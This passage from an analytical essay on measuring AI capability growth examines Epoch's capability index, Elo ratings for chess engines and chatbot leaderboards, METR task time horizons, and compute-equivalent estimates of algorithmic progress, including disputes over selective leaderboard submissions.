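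The new benchmarks may also have changed what the index measures. If they mainly test skills that developers were working hard to improve, the index could rise faster because it gives those skills more weight. In that case, the faster progress in mathematics and coding would be real, but it would not be an acceleration in general capability.

Randomly dropping benchmarks, as the 2025 paper did, can't rule out either problem, because the remaining benchmarks still shift towards newer and steeper tests at the same time.

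### Cross-checks on other measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for the same change in three other measures. It fitted eight curves to each series, including a straight line, separate lines for reasoning models and other models, and several smoothly accelerating curves. It then tested how well each curve, when fitted to earlier results, predicted later ones, mainly over the following six months.

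The pair of lines gave the best predictions for the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon measured by the research group METR, and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Some smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the evidence for an acceleration is stronger than the evidence for a particular date or growth rate. For an index built from WeirdML alone, a single straight line gave the best predictions.

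How much this answers the objection depends on what each measure has in common with the ECI:

| Measure | Acceleration? | Independent of the ECI in | Shared with the ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR time horizon | Yes | Its unit, human working time | A logistic curve, and a join between sets of short and long tasks |
| Mathematics index | Yes | Its data on individual questions, each with its own slope | A logistic curve, and several of the same benchmarks |
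| WeirdML index | No | Its use of a single benchmark throughout | A logistic curve |

The mathematics index is useful evidence against a simple error in the slopes, because its penalty still lets the slopes of individual questions differ by a factor of ten or more. The time horizon helps because its unit comes from people's working time instead of a model of benchmark scores. But both measures also move from easier to harder tasks as models improve, and either could be distorted where the easier tasks give way to the harder ones.

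WeirdML is the only one of the four measures that does not join different benchmarks, and the only one that shows no acceleration, as critics would predict. Epoch AI's alternative explanation is that recent training has not focused on WeirdML's setting, which gives models only five attempts and no outside tools. The series also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real break in the trend could easily go undetected.

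Together, the cross-checks make it likely that progress in mathematics and programming sped up. They don't establish that the rate doubled, because the measures that show an acceleration share assumptions that could exaggerate it. As Epoch AI points out, both fields are well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check answers automatically, so other kinds of work may not have sped up in the same way.

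### More than one ability

A single number works as a summary because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In the 2025 paper, the formula explained an average of 81% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 40 results. But Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding test, and often worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

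Greg Burnham found the same pattern in a principal components analysis, which identifies the few combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component was close to the general index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", meaning strong coding combined with weaker vision and mathematics.

The choice of index can change which model leads. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was 2 points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but 3 points behind on Epoch AI's separate software engineering index, at 164 to 167. The choice of skill can therefore matter as much as two or three months of progress at the current trend.

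A general index has to weight these skills. In national accounts, the weights come from prices. In the ECI, they depend on which benchmarks exist, how many models have taken them and how well each one separates those models. These weights are partly arbitrary. The 2025 paper notes that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight, although the questions would be the same.

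An obvious alternative is to estimate several abilities for each model:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(a_{b1}C_{m1} + a_{b2}C_{m2} + a_{b3}C_{m3} + a_{b4}C_{m4} - d_b\big)$$

Here each $C$ is one of the model's abilities, each $a$ is the importance of that ability on the benchmark, and $d_b$ sets the difficulty. A recent extension of the ECI uses this form with four abilities, adds a correction for guessing, and includes groups of people as well as AI models. No single scale can rank both people and models correctly, because most people do very well on abstract puzzles but score near chance on specialist science questions, while many models do the reverse.

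The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four-ability version predicts scores left out of the fit much better than a single-ability version does. But only 6% of the possible pairs of test-taker and benchmark have scores, and at first different runs of the program produced different sets of abilities. The researchers had to assume that experts are at least as good as less skilled people at everything, and that new models in a family usually improve on older ones. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

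If there are several abilities, growth accounting needs a separate output and residual for each. Combining them into a single growth rate requires deciding how much a point of scientific knowledge is worth relative to a point of skill at long tasks, which can't be determined from the benchmark scores.

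## Elo ratings

An Elo rating describes how often a player beats other players. Chess federations have used Elo ratings for decades, and researchers now rate chess programs and language models similarly. Growth accounting with Elo works fairly well for chess programs, because testers can run old programs on new computers and winning is the goal of the game. It works much less well for language models, because most of their work has no opponent.

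### From results to ratings

The Chessprogramming wiki's *Match Statistics* gives the standard formula for the score that player A should expect against player B, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

Here $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the two ratings. A 100-point lead gives an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead gives 91%, or odds of 10 to 1.

Behind this formula is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a positive strength $\pi$:

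$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \frac{\pi_A}{\pi_A+\pi_B}$$

If $R = 400\log_{10}\pi$ plus any constant, the two formulas are identical. They use the same logistic curve as the ECI, with an opponent in place of a benchmark. Strengths form a ratio scale, because a player with zero strength always loses and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds against everyone. Ratings form an interval scale, on which each doubling of strength adds about 120 points.

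Elo ratings measure only the odds of winning, and they depend on the pool of opponents. Under the Elo model, odds multiply, so if A beats B at 10 to 1 and B beats C at 10 to 1, A should beat C at 100 to 1. Real results don't follow this rule exactly. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) gives two figures for the gap between versions 3 and 13 of Stockfish, the leading chess program. In the Stockfish team's own tests, which match new versions against old ones, the gap is 631 points, which implies odds of 38 to 1. On a rating list that includes many other programs, it is 379 points, or 9 to 1.

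Large gaps are also hard to measure directly. When the same tester matched Stockfish 14 against Rebel 6, a much older program, Stockfish won all 1,000 games, which sets a minimum for the gap but no maximum. Rating lists estimate such gaps through intermediate opponents, which assumes that odds multiply.

### Hardware and software in chess

The input here is the compute a program uses to choose its moves, not training compute. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) measured the return to this compute by repeatedly halving Stockfish 8's thinking time and playing each version against the next slower one. The table groups the twelve halvings into sets of four.

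| Positions searched per move | Rating | Average gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 4,300 → 68,000 | 1903 → 2802 | 225 points |
| 68,000 → 1.1 million | 2802 → 3205 | 101 points |
| 1.1 million → 17.5 million | 3205 → 3302 | 24 points |

Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase, or 73 per doubling. That is far below this program's gain per doubling at the bottom of the table and three times its gain at the top.

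*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021, to separate hardware progress from software progress. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast over those years. In games of 30 seconds or less, an eightfold speed-up raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 Elo points, and Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13.

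The post divides the 189 points by the gap between the versions and concludes that compute explains 30–50% of the progress. But that gap compares the two versions on equal hardware, so it contains only the software gain. Hardware's share of the total is smaller:

| Measure | Hardware gain | Software gain | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo, rating list | 189 | 379 | 33% |
| Elo, Stockfish team's tests | 189 | 631 | 23% |
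| Doublings of compute | 3 (8x) | 5 (32x) | 38% |

These figures are rough. If each doubling adds fewer points than the one before, the first three of the five doublings should close at least 60% of the gap, but 189 points is only 50% of the smaller estimate of the gap and 30% of the larger.

Other estimates of hardware's share are higher. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50–100% as large as gains from hardware, which puts hardware's share between half and two-thirds. In the regression by Thompson and colleagues, computing power explains 88% of the variation in chess ratings.

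The regression and the experiments cover different periods, but the difference in method probably matters too. The regression can attribute to compute some gains that came from software improvements in the same decades, while the experiments change one thing at a time. The experiments also suggest that software mattered well before 2013, because Stockfish 8 would have played at about world-champion level on a good home computer from 1997, while the PC programs of the time reached that level only around 2006.

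However, "software" can include a lot of hidden compute. *Useful data*, a collection of the Stockfish project's test results, compares versions 7 to 15 on equal hardware. The largest step was version 12, which introduced a neural network for judging positions and gained 174 points in one set of tests. Training such networks takes compute, and the Stockfish team now trains them on over 100 billion positions evaluated by another program. An accounting that counts only the compute used during play puts the contribution of all this other compute in the residual.

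The AI researcher Paul Christiano anticipated the problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers* (2021), the proposal that prompted these experiments. He wanted to exclude knowledge that took more compute to produce than the older program's developers could have obtained, because including it would exaggerate the return to human research. He also noted that programmers adapt software to the computers of their day, so a new program's advantage may look small on old hardware and much larger on new hardware.

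### Draws near perfect play

Strong programs draw most of their games because neither side makes a losing mistake. If a share $d$ of the games are draws, the better player's score can't exceed $1-d/2$, so the measured rating gap can't exceed

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{2-d}{d}$$

This limit is 191 points when half the games are draws. *Experiments*, a collection of computer-chess tests, reports a draw rate of 89% for several finals between top programs. At that rate, the limit is only 38 points, even if the better program never loses.

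Draws therefore shrink the measured return to compute. In 2016 Andreas Strangmüller matched the program Komodo against a copy of itself that had half as much time, playing 3,000 games at each of eight speeds. The table below gives the results from the Chessprogramming wiki. Its last column applies the Elo formula to wins and losses alone.

| Time per game | Wins | Draws | Losses | Elo gain | Gain without draws |
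|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds against 10 | 45% | 49% | 6% | 144 | 355 |
| 43 minutes against 21 | 19% | 77% | 4% | 51 | 254 |

The gain from doubling the time falls by 65% on the usual scale but by only 28% when draws are excluded. Much of the apparent decline in the return to compute therefore comes from counting a draw as half a win. In the forum thread *Doubling of time control*, Kai Laskos extrapolated that at a rating of 3,700–3,800, Komodo would gain nothing from further doubling and would draw every game against itself.

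Testers can reduce the number of draws by starting games from openings that favour one side, with each program playing both sides in turn. This also changes the size of the rating gaps between programs. *Useful data* compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 in games with 10 or 60 seconds per player, plus a small time bonus for each move. One of its measures is based on the ratio of pairs of games won to pairs lost, ignoring ties.

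| Advantage of Stockfish 17 | 10-second games | 60-second games |
|---|---|---|
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 165 | 164 |
| Elo, balanced openings | 108 | 72 |
| Ignoring tied pairs, unbalanced openings | 185 | 221 |
| Ignoring tied pairs, balanced openings | 155 | 205 |
| Extra time Stockfish 14 needs to draw level | About 6x | About 16x |

With more time, the software advantage stays the same, shrinks by a third or grows, depending on the rating method. Measured in compute, the advantage nearly triples. The compute measure doesn't depend on how Elo is defined, and it fits Christiano's point about software adapting to bigger computers. But the 16x figure is an extrapolation, because Stockfish 14 was still behind even with eight times as much time.

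### Ratings from votes

Arena is the best-known leaderboard for language models. Researchers at UC Berkeley launched it in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and it was later called LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie. The site originally used Elo's method, which updates ratings after each contest. It then switched to the Bradley–Terry model, estimating the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable and converting them to an Elo-like scale.

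A 100-point lead therefore means that voters would prefer the higher-rated model about 64% of the time. But unlike the rules of chess, the prompts change over time. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reports that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 24% in April 2023 to 44% in January 2025. Prompts about mathematics and coding also became more common.

Such a shift can change ratings even when no model has changed. In one of the paper's simulations, model B beats model D 90% of the time on one kind of task and 20% of the time on another. If there are no ties, B leads D by 200 points when 80% of prompts are of the first kind, but trails by 115 when 80% are of the second.

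A model's rating gradually adjusts to a new mix of prompts only if the model keeps receiving votes. Singh and colleagues found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of its 243 public models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's rating reflects the prompts users sent while it was active. Comparing a retired model with a current one relies on intermediate models that answered different mixes of prompts, which makes estimates of growth over several years less reliable than estimates over a few months.

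Style also affects Elo ratings. Surge AI, which sells human-written data and ratings to AI developers, reviewed 500 votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters prefer answers that look impressive to answers that are right. Its main example is a version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick tuned for the leaderboard, which responded to a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis. Surge AI has a commercial interest in this conclusion, and its reviewers can be wrong too, but the example shows how a developer can tune a model to win votes without making it more useful.

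Singh and colleagues tested this more systematically by training three copies of a small model on equal amounts of data, with 0%, 30% or 70% of it taken from Arena contests. On Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 difficult Arena prompts, the share of wins against a Llama model rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, a gain of about 204 points under the Elo formula. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, accuracy fell from 66.5% to 65.9%. Growth accounting would record a large residual if it used the Arena-Hard result but none if it used MMLU.

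### Selective submission and the operators' reply

*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that Arena let developers test unreleased models anonymously and publish only the score of the one they released. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4 and 10 from Google. The best of several noisy scores is, on average, higher than the model's true rating.

They also estimated that Google's models received 19.2% of the leaderboard's data and OpenAI's 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which submits its own models to the leaderboard.

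The operators responded in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, and the two sides disagree on several points:

| Singh and colleagues | LMArena |
|---|---|
| Testing 20 private variants raises the best score by about 50 points in a simulation (a summary in the paper gives about 100 points for 10 variants) | The simulation assumes an arbitrary spread of scores; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and disappears as new votes arrive |
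| Two identical copies of a Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them | The confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise |
| Only a few favoured developers knew they could test many variants | The policy has been public since March 2024 and is open to everyone |
| Training on Arena data more than doubles the win rate | That experiment used a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, with no human votes |

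LMArena's reply is persuasive about noise. The identical copies had margins of error of about 20 points, so picking the best of 27 such copies would add roughly 20 points at first, and later votes would remove the bonus. But real variants also differ in what they are good at. Two different versions of a larger model that Cohere submitted scored 1059 and 1097. Those intervals overlap too, but if part of the gap reflects what voters like, new votes won't remove that part. LMArena regards finding the best variant as a benefit of testing. It is a problem for growth accounting, because a developer that tests more variants can raise its rating without improving its models in any other respect.

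Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first response avoided the main issue, that developers could hide their lower scores. In its longer reply, LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also said that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes. This would reduce the bias from noise, but it wouldn't reveal the other variants' scores, which Singh and colleagues had recommended doing.

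*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) cites these findings and concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a model's answers, rather than how well it performs in long, consequential tasks. A visitor who compares two short answers can rarely check whether a program will still work next month. But "persuasive" may be too harsh, since a correct answer is often also the more convincing one.

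### Tasks without an opponent

Even with honest submissions and careful voters, an Elo rating doesn't show how well a model does a job. Suppose two models attempt the same tasks, their successes are independent, and a model wins a contest when it succeeds and the other fails. A model that solves 2% of the tasks wins about twice as often as it loses against one that solves 1%. A model that solves 99% has the same record against one that solves 98%. The rating gap is therefore the same between two models that fail almost every task as between two that solve almost every task.

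An Elo residual can therefore show that new methods beat old ones more often at equal compute, provided that the opponents, prompts and voters stay comparable. It can't show how many more tasks a model completes or how much working time it saves. In chess, testers can convert the residual into compute by giving the old program more time until it plays as well as the new one. The same conversion for language model training would require retraining old models with more compute, because leaderboard votes can't show how much more they would need.

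## Task time horizons

The research group METR rates AI models by their time horizon, the length of task they can do, measured in minutes of human working time. Minutes have a true zero, so percentage growth in the horizon is well defined. It is less clear whether doubling the horizon is the same improvement at every length. If it is, the horizon's exponential growth describes steady progress in capability.

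### From human times to a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering and machine learning. Here are some examples:

| Human time | Task |
|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Pick out the shell script from four file names |
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
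| 56 minutes | Write a program that converts data to a new format, working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Rewrite a tool for testing trading strategies so that it runs about 30 times as fast |

The method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. The team collected over 800 attempts and estimated the lengths of another 21 tasks itself.
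2. Each AI model attempts each task about eight times, using software tools. Every attempt counts as a success or a failure.
3. For each model, a logistic curve relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length.
4. The model's 50% horizon is the length at which this curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Setting $p$ to 80% and solving for $t$ gives the 80% horizon, $h \cdot 4^{-1/\beta}$. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were 4–6 times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of 5 implies a $\beta$ of about 0.86, so a model would succeed about 36% of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

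A model's success rate can vary widely among tasks at its 50% horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always solves about a third, never solves another third, and sometimes solves the rest. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and AI models usually finish them several times faster.

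### The trend and the end of the scale

The frontier horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. Kwa and colleagues estimated that it doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizon doubled every 204 days.

Growth has been faster since then, though estimates differ.

| Period and source | Doubling time | Growth per year |
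|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2025, Kwa and colleagues | 207 days | 3.4x |
| 2024, ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* | 185 days | 3.9x |
| 2024, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) | Possibly 4 months | 8x |
| 2025 up to August, ryan_greenblatt | 135 days | 6.5x |

The two figures for 2024 imply very different yearly growth, which is unsurprising when so few models determine the trend. Whether progress really sped up in 2024 is disputed, as it is for the ECI.

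METR has since enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, in a version called Time Horizon 1.1, but this suite is also nearly too easy to measure the best models. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

The results for Claude Opus 4.6 show how imprecise the estimates are near that limit. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its 50% horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR estimates that only 19 of the tasks take people more than 8 hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. With so few failures on the longest tasks, it is hard to estimate the task length at which its success rate drops to half. Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of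 2026. In March, Cotra raised that prediction to over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it.

METR published a further revision on 20 November 2026, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the revision adds tasks that would take people far longer, and some that depend more on judgment. Horizons kept growing exponentially on some kinds of work, but models did worse when success was hard to check. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

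### Minutes or their logarithm

Suppose that a task's difficulty and a worker's ability affect working time in the following way:

$$\ln t = D - A$$

Here $D$ is the task's difficulty and $A$ is the worker's ability. One more unit of difficulty multiplies the completion time by about 2.7, and one more unit of ability divides it by the same factor. Psychologists often use models like this for tests without a time limit, because the logarithms of people's completion times, unlike the times themselves, tend to follow a bell curve.

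If an AI model has an even chance at tasks of difficulty $C$, its horizon is the time that METR's human testers need for such tasks, so

$$\ln h = C - A$$

Because the testers' ability $A$ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon is an interval scale of capability. On this view, the exponential growth of horizons reflects how long hard tasks take people more than how AI improves.

METR's data suggest that a large difference in working time need not reflect a large difference in ability. On a small set of real changes to METR's code, contractors took 5–18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. Few people would call the staff 18 times as capable, especially since much of their advantage came from knowing the code.

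The main argument for using minutes themselves is that employers pay for labour by the hour, so a ten-hour task costs ten times as much as a one-hour task. But a model whose horizon grows from one hour to ten can't necessarily do ten times as much work in total. Suppose tasks of one to two hours take up as many of the economy's working hours as tasks of two to four hours, and so on for each doubling of length. Then each doubling of the horizon adds the same number of hours, and the total rises with the logarithm of the horizon. With a different spread of hours, the total could rise faster or slower, so hourly pay alone doesn't settle whether to use minutes.

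AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's inventors, gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 as 290 minutes. METR later enlarged the task suite and corrected a mistake in its fitting. Its revised figures are 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for the next model, Opus 4.6, which came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

| Scale | Step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | Size relative to earlier progress |
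|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon in minutes | +426 minutes | 145% of all progress from zero to Opus 4.5 |
| 80% horizon in minutes | +40% | 40% of all progress from zero to Opus 4.5 |
| Logarithm of the 50% horizon | 1.3 doublings | 10% of the 13.1 doublings from GPT-2 to Opus 4.5 |

If each added minute of time horizon is an equal step in capability, the update to Opus 4.6 added more capability than all earlier AI progress combined. Critics of this linear reading consider that absurd. The error bars weaken the example, since a horizon of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 would make the gain only 25 minutes, while one of 66 hours would make it more than 12 times all earlier progress. But the critics find the same pattern between Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, where the estimates are more precise and the pattern also holds for the 80% horizon.

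Any quantity that more than doubles in one step gains more in that step than in all its earlier history. Economists accept this for national output because an extra dollar buys about as much whether the economy is large or small. The example therefore rules out the linear reading only if an extra minute of horizon matters less when the horizon is already long. That seems right for capability, since going from one minute to an hour takes a model from looking up facts to writing programs, while going from 10 hours to 11 changes very little.

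The pattern of AI successes also supports using the logarithm. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated each task's difficulty for AI from the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, then compared it with human time. Difficulty rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. So the logarithm is a better interval scale than minutes, but an imperfect one. Like the ECI, this difficulty scale relies on the logistic curve.

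### Why the ECI looks linear and the horizon exponential

The two measures use nearly the same formula:

| | Formula | Published number |
|---|---|---|
| ECI | $\sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$ | $C_m$, after a change of zero and unit |
| Time horizon | $\sigma\big(\beta\,(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$ | $h$ |

The logarithm of a model's time horizon corresponds to its ECI capability score, and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans corresponds to a benchmark's difficulty. If both methods track the same ability, linear growth in the ECI must be exponential growth in the horizon measured in minutes. Elo ratings are likewise a logarithmic scale for Bradley–Terry strengths.

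*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated the conversion from models that have both measurements. About 60% of them went into the fit, and the rest served as a check:

$$\text{horizon in minutes} = e^{\,3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

Here $C$ is the capability on the paper's original scale. The relationship between $C$ and the logarithm of the horizon has an $R^2$ of 0.85. The formula gives these horizons for three well-known models, some of which may have been in the fit:

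| Model | $C$ | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 137 minutes |

The error for GPT-5 is 32% when measured in minutes, but only 0.08 units of $C$, or about 2 points on today's ECI. The frontier gained 0.55 units a year, so the formula implies that horizons grew $e^{3.69 \times 0.55} \approx 7.6$-fold a year, doubling about every four months. The step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 is equivalent to 0.24 units, or nearly 6 points, which is about five months of progress at the recent trend of 14 points a year. The step took two and a half months, so this is fast, but it is far smaller than all the earlier progress in AI.

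A simple count of solved tasks gives much the same result as the time horizon. METR's tasks range from about 1 second to 30 hours, which is 16.7 doublings. If the tasks were spread evenly across that range, each doubling of the horizon would add another 6% of the tasks to those solved. Critics find almost exactly this in METR's results, where each doubling goes with a gain of 6 percentage points in the share of tasks solved.

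Nguyen and Fithian found an even closer match when they calculated an ability score for each AI model and, separately, a time horizon corrected for the flat stretch. After a linear rescaling, METR's log horizons were almost identical to the ability scores, and closer to them than to the corrected horizons. METR's fit assumes that difficulty rises linearly with log time, so its estimates reflect a model's performance on the whole suite more than the exact task length at which the model starts to fail. The published horizons may therefore be better measures of ability than of the task length a model can handle, at least for models with horizons between 2 and 30 minutes.

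### How the choice of tasks affects the horizon

The level of a horizon depends heavily on who does the tasks and how analysts treat the human data. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied these choices. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates a task's length, although almost half the attempts on the longer tasks in the original study failed. Accounting for these failures raised the horizons by 28–47%. If human times were systematically off by as much as two people typically differ, horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time never changed by more than 10%.

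The doubling time is more stable because multiplying all human times by the same number multiplies every horizon by that number without changing the growth rate. An error that varies with task length does change the growth rate. For example, METR may have used stronger professionals for harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not test this. Suppose METR measured one-minute tasks correctly, but its 10-hour tasks would take 20 hours for the people who did the short tasks. The longest task would then be 1,200 times as long as the shortest instead of 600 times, which is an 11% larger distance in logarithms. If the error grew evenly across that range, a measured doubling time of 207 days would really be 187 days.

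Kwa and colleagues may have seen a larger effect of this kind when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems with estimated human times. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the time estimates are too low for the easiest problems, which would make the early models' horizons too short and the measured growth too fast.

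The mix of short and long tasks also affects horizon estimates. METR's suite combines a set of very short tasks with sets of longer ones, and success rates drop suddenly at the task length where the sets meet. Kwa and colleagues found that without the short tasks, horizons grew about 20% faster from 2023 to 2025 than in the main trend from 2019.

Better performance on short tasks can lower a model's horizon, because it makes the fitted curve steeper and the curve then crosses 50% at a shorter task length. Opus 4.6 fails some short tasks, and when critics counted those failures as successes, its 50% horizon fell by about 25%, from 719 minutes to about 540. With that change alone, its gain over Opus 4.5 would no longer exceed all earlier progress.

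The slope also explains how the 50% horizon could rise by 145% and the 80% horizon by only 40%. If $\beta$ were the same for both models, the two horizons would grow by the same percentage. Nguyen and Fithian found that using one slope for all models predicts results on new tasks better than METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. Much of the difference between 145% and 40% may therefore come from noise in the slopes. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) reported that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, between a fifth and a sixth of its 50% horizon.

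METR found that horizons also grew exponentially in several other fields, but it expects them to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. In video understanding, it found only a weak relationship between how long tasks take humans and whether AI succeeds at them, so a horizon means little there.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolated horizons with data from inside AI companies. At 80% success, horizons predicted from models' ECI scores were 33 times as long as those measured on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those measured on Google's. If horizons double every four months, this gap equals about 20 months of progress. A constant gap would not change the growth rate, but Naam also reports that OpenAI's internal horizon grew more slowly than extrapolated from June to October 2026. Much of the companies'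 work is messier than METR's tasks, so the comparison is better evidence of how well horizons carry over to other work than of errors in METR's measurements.

### Very long tasks

Human time may stop being a good measure of difficulty for long projects. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. Cotra argues that most very long projects are partly like this. Several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but a team can split up a month of programming, and teams nearly always split up projects that take years.

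In the extreme case, a model that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could complete projects of any length by dividing them up. Its horizon would jump from 80 hours to infinity after a small improvement in ability, and taking logarithms wouldn't help. Cotra doubts that dividing projects up would fully work, because doing it well for a six-month project might take two months. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed instead measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need, which would lower the measured difficulty of projects that people can easily do in parallel.

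### Growth accounting with horizons

The dispute over minutes and logarithms matters less for growth accounting than one might expect. If the output is the horizon itself, the equation uses its growth rate, which is the change in $\ln h$. If the output is the log horizon on an interval scale, the weaker form of the accounting also uses the change in $\ln h$. Both lead to

$$\Delta \ln h = \varepsilon\,\Delta \ln T + \text{residual}$$

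where $T$ is training compute and $\varepsilon$ is the elasticity of the horizon. The residual and compute's share are identical. The two readings differ only in how they describe the result, as a constant percentage growth in capability or as a constant yearly step.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's 2025 study of compute slowdowns, which put the elasticity at about 0.45 and algorithmic progress at about 3.5x a year, applies this equation to a seven-month doubling time. Those numbers imply that compute grew about fourfold a year. On the logarithmic reading, the elasticity means that each tenfold increase in compute adds about 1.5 doublings to the horizon. Here is the same calculation with the faster trends, keeping the elasticity and the growth of compute fixed:

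| Doubling time | Growth of the horizon, $\Delta \ln h$ | Contribution of compute | Residual | Algorithmic progress in units of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 1.19 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 3.5x a year |
| 135 days | 1.87 | 0.62 | 1.25 | 16x a year |
| 4 months | 2.08 | 0.62 | 1.46 | 25x a year |

If the doubling time is four months instead of seven, the residual is 2.6 times as large, algorithmic progress is about seven times as large, and compute's share of the growth falls from 52% to 30%.

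The last two rows may overstate the change in algorithms because none of the models used to estimate the elasticity is a reasoning model. If extra compute lengthens reasoning models' horizons more than it does other models' horizons, the calculation counts some of compute's contribution as algorithmic progress. An elasticity of 0.79 would bring the last row back to 3.5x a year. Testing this would require measuring the horizons of reasoning models that share the same training methods but differ in compute.

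## Compute-equivalent units

The indices so far measure how capable a model is, in nats, points or minutes. Researchers can instead measure how much compute better methods save. If this year's methods need a quarter of the compute that last year's needed for an equally capable model, algorithms improved fourfold. Researchers don't have to convert that gain into points of capability, so unequal intervals on the capability scale don't matter. But the result can still depend on the capability level and the old method chosen for the comparison. Published estimates for language models range from about twofold to 60-fold a year.

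### Efficiency, effective compute and gain

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) held performance constant because gains in accuracy, Elo and loss are hard to compare. They note that going from 94.99% to 99.99% accuracy is much more impressive than going from 89% to 94%. Their fixed target was the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks. They retrained later designs and recorded how much compute each needed to match it. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images, and each pass took half as much computation.

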